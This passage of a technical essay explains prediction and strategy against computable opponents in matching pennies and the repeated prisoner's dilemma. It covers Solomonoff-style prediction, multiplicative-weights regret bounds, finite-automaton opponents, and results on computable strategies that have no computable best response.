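The vote needs a move from every remaining candidate program, but some programs stop producing moves partway through a match. The pursuer may therefore wait forever unless it gives up on them at some point, and giving up too soon may rule out the evader's own program merely because it is slow.

In theory, the pursuer can remove the silent programs. Hutter does the equivalent by redistributing their weight among the programs that do produce output, and proves that the predictor still makes only finitely many errors on any sequence a program can produce. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls a predictor "universally reliable" if it converges on all such sequences. But no one can run Hutter's predictor exactly, because of the halting problem.

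A bound on running time solves the problem. If the pursuer knows that the evader always moves within 1,000 steps, it can discard any candidate that takes longer. With 1,024 candidates, each vote takes about a million steps, and the pursuer still makes at most ten errors.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a solution that needs no time limit, but the pursuer must know how many programs of at most n bits will output a move in every round. Each round, the pursuer runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until that many have output a move, then follows one whose earlier moves match the evader's. Early on, programs that will later stop producing moves may output one before the evader's program does, which can cause errors. Eventually all such programs have stopped, and the pursuer predicts correctly from then on. The required number is only about n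 bits long, but no program can calculate it for every n.

### An opponent that computes the prediction

The vote is deterministic, so Putnam's diagonal construction defeats it. An evader with enough computing power runs the vote, plays the opposite and wins every round.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, had described the same contest between people. He imagined a person whose main aim is to falsify any prediction of their choice. If this person knows everything the predictor knows, they can repeat the predictor's reasoning and then choose something else. The predictor would have a one-half chance of success against someone choosing at random between two options, but would never succeed against this strategy. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable however much the predictor knows.

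Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that Scriven's argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. The predictor has to allow for the other person's calculations, and that person has to reproduce the predictor's. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor has time to finish, but the predictor has to guess if only the other person does. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some opponent it can't predict, but they deny that this means there is an opponent whom no predictor can predict.

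For programs, the outcome then depends on which side can compute for longer. An evader limited to 1,000 steps a move can't defeat the million-step vote above, because the evader is one of the candidates and the pursuer makes at most ten errors against it. But an evader with two million steps a move can run the entire vote itself and win every round.

Such an evader doesn't have to be much longer than the pursuer, because it only has to contain the pursuer's program and reverse its output. Legg proves that this adds at most a fixed number of bits. A computable predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of at most n bits must therefore be at least roughly n bits long, even if it has unlimited time and data.

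Dowe calls a sequence built to defeat a predictor in this way a "red herring sequence", and the puzzle behind it the "elusive model paradox". If the best possible predictor were a program, a slightly longer program could run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The best predictor ought to learn such a simple pattern, but it would always be wrong because the sequence is defined to contradict it. Brand and Dowe explain that the resolution relies on the halting problem. The best predictor isn't a program, so the sequence that contradicts it can't be generated by a program either.

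A player who could use the simplicity prior exactly would therefore be safe from any evader known to be a program. *Does Solomonoff always win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the case where the sequence need not come from a program. It compares two games. In one, players state probabilities and score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual move. In the other, they must name a move and win or lose a dollar.

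Under logarithmic scoring, the simplicity prior's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, even on a sequence chosen to defeat it. If it must instead name a single move each round, such a sequence can make every prediction wrong. On that same sequence, either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 is right at least half the time.

Both results hold for the same sequence because the predictor's probabilities approach one half. A rival who always states 50% loses exactly one bit a round under the logarithmic score. The predictor always gives the actual move a probability of 50% or less, so it loses at least that much. Its total extra loss is bounded, so its probabilities can't stay far from one half for long. But a player who must name a move has to turn even a probability of 50.001% into a definite guess, which is then wrong. Matching pennies has exactly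 these rules, so a pursuer can't dismiss the problem by objecting, as one commenter did, that the game unfairly amplifies tiny errors.

### Adding coin flips to the vote

In the comments on the LessWrong post, the user paulfchristiano proposed using multiplicative weights. All N candidates start with a weight of 1. In each round, the pursuer picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and plays the move it predicts. The pursuer then multiplies the weight of every candidate that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, so wrong candidates lose weight but are not eliminated.

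We measure the method by its regret, which is the pursuer's expected number of errors minus the number made by the best single candidate on the same record. Let p be the share of weight on the wrong move in a given round, which is also the pursuer's chance of an error. After that round, the total weight is multiplied by 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)), which is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. If P is the sum of p over all T rounds, the final total weight is at most N × e^(−ηP + Tη²/8).

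A candidate that made L errors still has weight e^(−ηL), which can't be more than the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

P − L ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η is the square root of 8 ln N/T, which makes the regret at most the square root of (T/2) ln N. This theorem is from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. With 1,024 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 186 errors, or just under 2% of the rounds. The learning rate is about 0.074, so each wrong prediction reduces a candidate's weight by around 7%.

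*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that a bound of this kind holds for every sequence, on average over the pursuer's coin flips, so the evader doesn't have to be on the list of candidates. The evader may even know all the weights, as long as it can't see the pursuer's coin flips before it moves. If the pursuer doesn't know how long the match will last, it can lower the learning rate over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a regret bound of √(T ln N) for this version, or about 263 errors here.

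The table gives the most errors each rule can make in 10,000 rounds with 1,024 candidates, assuming the candidates include "always heads" and "always tails". For the two rules that randomize, the figures are expected errors.

| Pursuer's rule | Evader is one of the candidates | Evader computes the rule and plays against it |
|---|---|---|
| Try candidates in turn | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 10,000 |
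| Multiplicative weights | 97 | 5,186 |
| Fair coin | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The same proof gives the 97, because the limit tightens to (ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)) when one candidate is never wrong. The 5,186 is the regret plus the errors of the better constant candidate, which is wrong in at most half the rounds. Compared with the majority vote, the pursuer can lose up to 87 more rounds against a simple opponent, but it avoids losing thousands to a hostile one.

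As Legg points out, an evader with enough computing power can estimate any randomised pursuer's probabilities and limit it to winning about half the rounds, just as G did to H in the halting game.

Regret also compares the pursuer's score only with what each candidate would have scored against the moves the evader actually made. If different play would have changed those moves, the pursuer can have low regret and still score poorly.

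### Computing the weights over all programs

The same proof works with infinitely many candidates if each n-bit program starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. The term ln N becomes n ln 2, so a ten-bit program has the same regret limit as before. With the same learning rate, the limit for a 100-bit program is just over 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds.

To use this method, however, the pursuer has to find out what every program would have played, including those that never answer. A later LessWrong post, *A math problem I’m trying to figure out now*, examines how hard this is. A program can approximate the weights of the simplicity prior from below, with estimates that only rise. According to the post, this does not seem to hold for multiplicative weights over all strategies that can be approximated from below. A program can still approximate these weights, but its estimates may rise or fall, so the pursuer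 never knows how close they are. The writer adds in a comment that they may have failed to find a proof.

The post asks whether some other strategy could have this property and still finish within a constant of every rival that has it. A commenter argued that none could, using a sequence of random bits and two rivals, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The commenter later doubted the argument because a random sequence can take a very long time to return to equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

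A simpler calculation shows that no strategy, computable or not, can stay within a fixed number of errors of both constant rivals for every T. Averaged over all possible sequences of T bits, every strategy wins exactly as many rounds as it loses, but the better of the two constant rivals averages about √(2T/π) more wins than losses. At T = 10,000 that is about 80 more wins than losses, or 40 fewer errors than any strategy averages, and the gap grows with T. With only these two candidates, multiplicative weights have a regret limit of 59 errors at the same T, so there isn't much room for improvement.

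This leaves open whether a strategy with the property could match multiplicative weights, whose regret per round can be made as small as the pursuer likes if the match is long enough. A pursuer with an ordinary computer can avoid the question by limiting the list. With 1,024 candidates and 1,000 steps for each move, a match of 10,000 rounds takes about ten billion steps. The pursuer is then not guaranteed to keep up with programs longer or slower than the list allows, but can still expect to lose no more than about 52% of the rounds to any opponent.

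## The repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a small memory

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs to predict more than the opponent's next move, because a defection now may end the opponent's cooperation later. This effect is easiest to study when the opponent has a small memory, since we can then list every state it could be in.

### Opponents as small machines

Here are three familiar strategies as finite automata, the simple machines introduced earlier, each of which starts in state A:

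| Machine | State | Its move | Next state if the player cooperates | Next state if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | A | Cooperate | A | A |
| **Tit for tat** | A | Cooperate | A | B |
| | B | Defect | A | B |
| **Grim trigger** | A | Cooperate | A | B |
| | B | Defect | B | B |

The machine's only memory is its current state. Tit for tat and grim trigger differ only in which state they move to from B when the player cooperates.

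A player who knows the machine can represent it as a graph, with the machine's states as nodes and the player's own moves as edges, each with a payoff. Because there are only finitely many states, endless play must keep returning to some of them. Chen notes that the player gets the highest long-run average by reaching the loop with the highest average payoff and staying on it. The player only needs to check loops that visit no state twice.

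Tit for tat has three such loops. Cooperating in A forever yields 3 a round, defecting in B forever yields 1, and alternating between the two states yields 5 and then 0, for an average of 2.5. The player should therefore cooperate. Against grim trigger, cooperating in A also yields 3, but once the machine enters B it never leaves, and the best loop there yields 1. Against a machine that always cooperates, the player should defect every time and earn 5 a round.

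The early rounds of an endless match don't affect a player's average score. To make them count, suppose each round matters 0.9 times as much as the one before, as it would if the match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The 0.9 is called the discount factor. One point in every round is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and steady mutual cooperation, at 3 points per round, is worth 30.

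Let V(A) and V(B) be the most the player can earn from each state of tit for tat onwards. Then

V(A) = max(3 + 0.9 V(A), 5 + 0.9 V(B)),

V(B) = max(0.9 V(A), 1 + 0.9 V(B)).

In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is V(A) = 30 and V(B) = 27, so the player should cooperate in both states. Defecting once from A would yield 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. Against grim trigger, V(B) is only 10, so defecting from A yields 14.

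The best strategy against tit for tat depends on how patient the player is. Always cooperating is best when the discount factor is above 2/3, alternating between defection and cooperation when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defecting when it is below 1/4.

Against an opponent that looks back a fixed number of rounds, the player has a best response that depends only on those same rounds, even if the player could remember the whole match. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves this.

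Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that a player can find a best response to known machines in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, as it is against a single opponent. The problem becomes hard if that number can grow, because the player has to track every machine's state at once, and ten machines with ten states each have ten billion combinations.

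A player who is an automaton may still be unable to do the search. Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it, although a Turing machine always can.

### What a test defection costs

Now suppose the player doesn't know which machine the opponent is running. With probability p the opponent always cooperates, and otherwise it plays grim trigger. The player can tell the two apart only by defecting.

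Cooperating forever is worth 30. If the player defects, the next round shows which machine it is, but by then grim trigger will never cooperate again. Defecting is worth 50 against the machine that always cooperates and 14 against grim trigger, so it pays when

50p + 14(1 − p) > 30, or p > 4/9.

Replace grim trigger with tit for tat and the threshold almost disappears. The player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while watching the reply, and then play the best response. Against tit for tat this earns 5, then 0, then steady cooperation, for a total of 5 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Against the machine that always cooperates, it earns 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2. The test pays when

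48.2p + 29.3(1 − p) > 30, or p > 1/27, about 3.7%.

The player loses 0.7 points by testing an opponent that plays tit for tat, compared with 16 if it plays grim trigger. The possible gain is similar in both cases, so the value of learning depends mainly on whether the opponent forgives. If p is above about 46%, the player should also defect in the second round of the test, because an opponent that always cooperates is then likely enough to justify risking a longer punishment from tit for tat.

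A player who knows only that the machine has at most two states has more possibilities to consider. Of the 26 strategies such machines can play, two rounds of mutual cooperation rule out 21. The five that remain react differently to a defection:

| Machine | After the player defects | Best response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Keeps cooperating | Always defect | 50 |
| Tit for tat | Defects until the player cooperates | Cooperate | 30 |
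| Grim trigger | Defects forever | Cooperate | 30 |
| Punish once | Defects for one round | Always defect | 31.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defects until the player defects again | Always defect | 31.1 |

If all five strategies are equally likely, always defecting earns 28.0 points on average, less than the 30 from cooperating. A player who defects twice, then cooperates once and adapts to the replies can earn about 30.5. Testing the opponent this way gains about half a point over cooperating, but it would do worse than cooperating if grim trigger were slightly more likely.

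### Every small machine against every other

Giving all small machines equal weight is one way to form a belief about the opponent. In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram ran every distinct two-state machine against every other, and did the same with three-state machines. He counts 22 machines with two states, four fewer than the 26 strategies above, and 956 with three.

Grim trigger had the highest average score among the two-state machines in the prisoner's dilemma, although it took the lead only after 13 rounds. Tit for tat ranked much lower. Among the three-state machines, the top rankings took more than 500 rounds to settle.

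Grim trigger does well here because most of these machines don't reward cooperation. Each of the 26 machines has a counterpart with its moves reversed, so on average they cooperate half the time against a player who always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, that player earns an average of 3 a round, the same as from mutual cooperation. Over all 26 machines, the long-run average is 3.23 a round for grim trigger and 2.43 for tit for tat.

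Wolfram had long been suspicious of Axelrod's result because it depended on which programs people happened to submit. His enumeration avoids this dependence, but it gives equal weight to machines that nobody would choose to submit. A player facing a program that someone wrote should probably expect more reciprocity than from a machine picked at random from the enumeration.

Larger machines did better against smaller ones. Wolfram's averages for the prisoner's dilemma are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better. The best two-state machine averaged −0.87 against all the two-state machines, the best three-state machine −0.80, and the best four-state machine −0.77. A ten-state machine reached −0.73. There are too many ten-state machines to try them all, so Wolfram found the ten-state machine by making random changes and keeping those that didn't lower its score.

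In matching pennies, the same method produced a ten-state machine that eventually won every round against every two-state machine. It settled into different groups of states against different opponents, much as Li's program switched strategies after identifying its opponent. Against the 956 three-state machines, it averaged 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Opponents that take too long to learn

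Planning becomes much harder as the list of candidate automata grows. In *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Ben-Porath (1990) studies a player who assigns probabilities to the automata the opponent might be using. No polynomial-time method can find a best response in general, or even check whether a given automaton is one. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed in advance.

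Planning is difficult because each of the player's moves can change the state of every candidate at once. The player must therefore plan for every combination of states, counting "ruled out by the record" as an extra state for each candidate. Three ten-state candidates give at most 11³ = 1,331 combinations, while twenty could give nearly 10²¹.

Even a player with unlimited computing power may need a very long match. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a machine that defects until the player happens to play its password, a particular sequence of cooperations and defections. The machine then cooperates for as long as the player defects, and starts over if the player cooperates.

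A machine with n states can have a password of n − 1 moves. A player who knows the password can enter it and then earn the highest payoff in every round. But however a player without the password chooses moves, there is some password of that length that the player won't enter in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves. Against a 21-state machine with that password, the player would earn at most 1 point per round for more than a million rounds.

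Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how patient the player is. Suppose the password is ten moves long, all 1,024 possibilities are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9. The player can try the all-defection password without losing points, but trying any other means cooperating against a defector, which loses 1 point immediately. Each later round can complete at most one new password, so the expected gain from the entire search is less than 0.4 points. This player should defect forever, even though cracking the password would earn 5 points a round.

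A player can recover from any mistake against this machine, since the player can always enter the password later. Grim trigger can be identified with a single defection, but it then defects forever. Learning may therefore fail to benefit a player either because it does permanent damage or because it takes too long.

Permanent damage also makes it harder to define good play against an unknown machine. No strategy can be best against both grim trigger and a machine that always cooperates, because the player should never defect against the first or cooperate with the second. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a "grace period" of some number of rounds, after which the player must do as well as anyone could after making the same moves up to that point. They prove that a computable strategy can meet this standard against every finite automaton. Gilboa and Samet had earlier shown that the player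 needs no grace period if the opponent's machine can get from any state to any other, as tit for tat can.

Matching pennies is much easier, because the opponent has no way to punish or reward a player who can predict its moves. The vote from the previous section would make at most 76 errors against a ten-state machine, but would require running about 10²³ candidates. Fortnow and Whang's method needs only a polynomial number of rounds and steps. The player repeats a test sequence and uses the replies to work out which state the machine is in. When two states give the same replies but later behave differently, the player lengthens the sequence to distinguish them. Eventually the player wins for long enough to recognise a repeating cycle, and from then on wins every round. If the player doesn't know how many states the machine has, they start by assuming two and double that number whenever the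 method fails.

There may be no best response to a machine that flips coins. Fortnow and Whang give an example in matching pennies where a player who shows tails for k rounds and then heads forever averages 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The average rises with each extra round of tails before the switch, but a player who never switches earns −1.

### Opponents that remember only the last few rounds

If an opponent's move depends only on the player's last m moves, a defection stops affecting its play after m rounds. Tit for tat is an example with m = 1. Tit for two tats, with m = 2, defects only if the player's last two moves were both defections. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers it and earns 4 a round on average.

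*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that respond only to how often the player has made each move, either over the whole match or over the last m rounds. One common type of opponent plays whichever move would have earned the most against those past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this opponent always defects, so the player can't influence it.

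In other games the player can exploit this rule. In one version of matching pennies, the opponent wants to match and may also pass for a tiny sure gain. A player who announces that they will flip a fair coin earns 0, because the opponent passes. A player who alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, does better. After an odd number of rounds, the record contains more tails than heads, so the opponent shows tails while the player shows heads. After an even number, the record is balanced and the opponent passes. The player therefore averages half a point a round. Ahmadi and colleagues call the gain over the best announced strategy the "deception bonus".

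A player may know m and a list of possible rules, but not which rule the opponent uses. If the rules are deterministic, the player can choose moves to which two candidates would respond differently, watch the reply, and rule out at least one. This takes on the order of m rounds for each candidate.

If the opponent randomises, a single reply may not rule out any candidate. For an opponent that remembers the last m rounds, the player prepares a sequence of 2m moves for each candidate. The first m moves set up the opponent's memory, and the rest are chosen to exploit it. The player then treats the sequences like slot machines with unknown payouts, trying them all and gradually favouring those with the highest payoffs. With N candidates, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1 a round, the method earns at least half of the best possible total, minus a loss on the order of √(NmT) + m. For ten candidates,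 a memory of five rounds and a million rounds of play, the square root is about 7,000.

The theorem assumes that the player has a blank move that gives both sides zero and can be used to reset the opponent's memory. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Still, any m moves will push the earlier ones out of the opponent's memory.

Planning can be hard even when the player knows the opponent's rule. For a game with two moves on each side, an exact plan takes on the order of 2ᵐ⁺³T steps, where m is the opponent's memory in rounds and T is the number of rounds played. With 1,000 rounds, that is about eight million steps for a memory of ten rounds and nearly 10¹⁶ for a memory of 40. A plan that guarantees half the best total needs only about 60 million steps for a memory of 40, ignoring constant factors. If the opponent counts every move since the start,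 even getting within a fixed factor of the best total is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In one small game of this kind, the player needs 12,901 rounds to bring about the only move that earns any points.

Ahmadi and colleagues also generated random games, 500 for each setting, and measured the deception bonus against the rule that plays whatever would have done best so far. The bonus was much larger on average in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, than in games with unrelated payoffs.

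### When the opponent chooses its machine

So far the opponent's machine has been fixed. If the opponent instead chooses its machine to maximize its payoff, a limit on memory can make cooperation stable where it otherwise would not be.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, T, and no limit on memory, the temptation to defect in the last round leads both players to defect throughout, as explained earlier. But a machine that cooperates until the last round and then defects has to count to T, which takes T states. Suppose each player can have at most T − 1 states and both choose grim trigger. A machine that deviates by defecting must first do so by round T − 1. If it waits until then, it gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in the last, so it is no better off. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

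Much larger machines can cooperate too. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys results including his 1985 theorem about matches of T rounds. For any whole number k, if T is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. These machines may have more than enough states to count the rounds. In the equilibrium, each player therefore chooses an opening pattern of moves at random. The other machine needs so many states to respond to all the possible patterns that it has too few left for counting.

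Halpern reports a sharper version by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in which only one player's number of states needs a limit. For an average payoff above 2.9 in a long enough match, that number must be below about 2^(T/132). If both players have at least 2^(T−1) states, constant defection is again the only equilibrium.

A program needs little memory to reach these limits, because the number of states doubles with every bit. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, so the 2.9 result covers it only in matches of more than a million rounds. In a match of 100 rounds, two programs with 99 bits of memory each have enough states to rule out cooperation.

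Memory matters in a similar way in matching pennies. A player with n states can flip n coins in advance and repeat the results forever. Neyman presents a theorem by Ben-Porath that an opponent gains almost nothing from having more states unless its number of states grows exponentially with n. With enough states, it can learn the sequence and win nearly every round. Just recording 20 flips takes about a million states, or 20 bits of memory.

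An opponent may also prefer a small machine because extra states take resources to build or run. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studies players in an endless match who prefer the machine with the highest average payoff and, if payoffs are equal, the one with the fewest states. Each player's machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the match.

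Grim trigger can't sustain cooperation if players prefer the simpler of two machines that earn the same. When both players use it, neither machine ever enters its punishing state, so either player can drop that state and earn the same with one state instead of two. But the other player should then defect, because the simpler machine always cooperates.

In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988), players choose their machines once, before the match. If they care about payoff first and prefer a smaller machine only to break ties, cooperation can survive when both machines begin by using their punishing states. Suppose each machine defects for two rounds and then cooperates, and repeats the opening if the other departs from this pattern. Both earn 3 a round in the long run. A smaller machine can't get through the opening and then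 cooperate, and one that always defects earns 1, 1 and 5 in turn, for an average of 2⅓. This arrangement fails under Rubinstein's original rule, because both players could discard the states they no longer need after the opening.

Chen proposes that players look one step further ahead. In his "lean equilibrium", a player drops a state only if the simpler machine would still leave both sides with no reason to change. Two grim triggers then form an equilibrium, because dropping the punishing state would give the other player a reason to defect.

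A player facing a hidden machine may want to know whether its author deletes unused code. Deleting code that never runs may turn grim trigger into a machine that always cooperates. If the player believes the probability of this is above 4/9, the best response at a discount factor of 0.9 is to defect.

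## The repeated prisoner's dilemma against an unrestricted program

Every finite automaton has a best response that another automaton can play. But some computable strategies have a best response that no program can play, even one that has the opponent's source code and unlimited time to compute between moves.

The problem was less severe in the halting game, because for each deterministic G some program could reply perfectly. An endless match can include infinitely many questions, so one fixed opponent can defeat every program.

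### An opponent that asks questions

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, show how to build such an opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, one version works like this:

1. Number all Turing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, consider what machine n does when its input is its own number.
2. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test rounds. The player's move in round 2ⁿ counts as an answer about machine n. Cooperating means "it outputs 0", and defecting means "it outputs something else".
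3. After each round T, the opponent runs every machine it has asked about so far, giving machine n a total of T − n steps.
4. The opponent cooperates until one of these machines stops and shows that the player's answer was wrong, or until the player defects outside a test round. After that, it defects forever.

| What machine n does | Safe move in round 2ⁿ |
|---|---|
| Stops and outputs 0 | Cooperate |
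| Stops and outputs something else | Defect |
| Never stops | Either |

Suppose machine 3 stops after 20 steps and outputs 0, but the player defected in round 8. By the end of round 23, the opponent has run machine 3 for 20 steps and obtained its output, so it defects from round 24 on.

The opponent always moves after finitely many steps, because it never waits for a machine to stop. It also needs little computing power. After 1,000 rounds, it has asked about nine machines and run them for fewer than 9,000 steps in total.

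A player who always gave safe answers and cooperated in all other rounds would average 3 a round in the long run, because the test rounds become too rare to affect the average. A player whose wrong answer is discovered can earn at most 1 a round from then on, so their long-run average is also at most 1.

Dargaj and Simonsen use test rounds at powers of two in their results on equilibria. Their simplest version, as written in 2020, doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma. Its two answers are the player's best replies to two different moves by the opponent. Both replies are to defect, so a player who always defects would pass every test. Letting any two different moves serve as the answers fixes this.

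### Why every program eventually gives a wrong answer

Let A be the set of numbers n for which machine n outputs 0 on input n, and let B be the set for which it outputs something else. These sets are recursively inseparable, which means that they have no members in common and that no program that always gives an answer can sort all numbers into two groups with all of A in one and all of B in the other. Numbers outside A and B may go in either group.

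To see why, suppose some program sorted them, printing 1 for every number in A and 0 for every number in B. This program is on the list of machines, say as machine k. If it prints 0 on input k, then k is in A by definition, so it should have printed 1. If it prints 1, then k is in B, so it should have printed 0.

A program that always made the safe move would do this sorting. We could simulate its match against the opponent up to round 2ⁿ, then print 1 if the program cooperates in that round and 0 if it defects. But this simulation is also a machine on the list, and the program must make the unsafe move in the round for that machine. If the program cooperates there, the machine prints 1, which makes defecting the safe move, and if it defects, the machine prints 0, which makes cooperating the safe move.

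Asking about A and B lets the opponent detect every wrong answer after finitely many steps. If it asked instead whether machine n ever halts, a player could always answer yes and never be caught, because no amount of simulation proves that a machine will run forever.

Secret coin flips let H win half the time in the halting game, but they don't help here. Dargaj and Simonsen leave mixed strategies for future work, but we can settle the question for this opponent with a counting argument like the one used against H. Suppose a program that flips coins had some chance above zero of never giving a wrong answer. Then some initial sequence of flips must raise that chance above three quarters, and we can write that sequence into the program. For each question, we now simulate the program on more and more sequences of further flips until one answer's total probability exceeds one quarter. An unsafe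 answer can never reach that probability, and at least one answer must, so this procedure would separate A from B, which no program can do. A player who flips coins is therefore caught with probability 1.

A player who has the opponent's code can easily predict its next move at every point. In matching pennies, that would be enough to win every round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the player has to know what the opponent will discover in the distant future, and a correct belief about which program it is facing isn't enough to work that out.

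### Knoblauch and the results that followed

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the first result of this kind, for players who care about their long-run average payoff. She constructed two computable strategies. One has a best response but none that is computable, and the other has no best response at all.

In Dargaj and Simonsen's version of the second, the opponent defects until the player first defects, in round t. After that, it defects only in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. A player who keeps defecting averages (5t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 3 for t = 1, 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99. Delaying the first defection by one more round always raises this average, but a player who never defects earns 0.

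Discounting removes this second problem, because a payoff is now worth less the longer the player waits for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player should first defect in round 2, for a total discounted payoff of about 29.4.

Nachbar and Zame proved in 1996 that in a large class of discounted games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen add that such strategies can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player gains by deviating after any history of moves. This answers the objection that only an opponent indifferent to its own payoff would play this way. However, the other player in such an equilibrium can't be a program.

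The opponent described above wouldn't defeat a player who discounts at 0.9. When the safe answer is to cooperate, defecting earns 2 extra points immediately, and a punishment that starts more than about 22 rounds later reduces the player's discounted payoff by less than that. The player can therefore run machine n for a limited time and ignore anything it might do afterwards. To defeat a discounting player, an opponent has to make the two answers almost equally profitable in the short run, so that even a very late punishment determines which is better.

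Fortnow and Whang had already strengthened Knoblauch's result in 1994. Permanent punishment is limited evidence against computable players because once the opponent defects forever, the player's best response is to defect too, so a program that always defects is optimal after a grace period. Fortnow and Whang's opponent forgives, and a computable player still can't do well against it.

The opponent divides the match into phases, each twice as long as the last. In certain rounds it tests the player against some program i from a list of all programs, and the player fails if it makes the move that program i would make after the same history. The opponent later detects the failure by running program i, then defects for one whole phase. It tests against every program infinitely often. A player that is program i always makes program i's move, so it fails every test against program i.

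Fortnow and Whang's payoffs give 4 for defecting against a cooperator. By its end, each punishing phase makes up about half of the match so far, so a program that earned 4 a round before the phase and 1 during it would average 2.5. A player who could always do the opposite of program i would average 4. This opponent runs in polynomial time, so limiting opponents to polynomial time doesn't restore a computable best response, or even one within a point of the best average.

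The figure of 2.5 depends partly on how we score an endless match. If there is no punishment in the next two phases, the average can climb back to 3.25 and then to about 3.6. Fortnow and Whang score a player by the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, so these recoveries don't raise the score.

### Which games have such opponents

Dargaj and Simonsen's condition compares two numbers from the table of payoffs for a single round. One is the highest payoff the player can get in any outcome. The other is the player's minmax payoff, which is what the player earns when the opponent picks the most damaging move and the player knows it and makes the best reply. If the highest payoff is greater than the minmax payoff, the repeated game has a computable strategy with no computable best response, although a best response exists. If the two are equal, it has none. (The player also needs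 at least two moves to choose from.)

| Game | Best reply to each of the opponent's moves earns | Minmax payoff | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 if the opponent cooperates, 1 if it defects | 1 | 5 |
| Matching pennies | 1 if the opponent shows heads, 1 if it shows tails | 1 | 1 |

Minmax differs from the guarantee. In matching pennies, the guarantee is 0 because the player must choose without knowing the opponent's move.

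The condition works because it measures whether the opponent can punish. In the prisoner's dilemma the opponent can hold the player to a payoff of 1 by defecting, so it can withhold a higher payoff from a player who answers wrongly. In matching pennies a player who knows the opponent's next move wins 1 whatever that move is. The player can play a best response to a computable strategy just by running it one move at a time and matching the result. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way.

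Fortnow and Whang show that one program eventually wins every round of matching pennies against any polynomial-time opponent, even if the opponent's code is hidden. Like Brand and Dowe's pursuer, the program tests guesses about which program it is facing, one at a time.

If the opponent's strategy must also be part of an equilibrium, some equilibrium of the repeated game must give the player more than the minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma also passes this test, since mutual cooperation gives 3. Dargaj and Simonsen give Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as an example of a game that passes only the first test. An opponent in Deadlock can reward the right answers only by giving up points of its own.

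### What a player who expects a simple opponent should make of this

These opponents can be short programs. The one based on questions about Turing machines needs a simulator, a counter and a punishment rule, which would take about a page in an ordinary programming language. So a player who assumes only that the opponent's code is short can't rule it out.

The simplicity prior gives this program positive weight, but very little compared with grim trigger. If the program is 500 bits longer, it starts with about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ times the weight. A player with this prior would therefore start by treating the opponent as grim trigger and would cooperate in every round. The two programs look the same until a machine stops with an output other than 0, and by then the player can no longer benefit from knowing which one it faces.

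In a match of fixed length, a best response is a list of moves, which a program can store. A match of a million rounds has only 19 test rounds, so the program needs only 19 correct answers. The argument that every program must fail also doesn't show that the failure comes early. If the player's code is 1,000 bits long, the machine built from it has a number k with at least about 1,000 binary digits, and the question about that machine comes in round 2ᵏ. The player may well make a mistake before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

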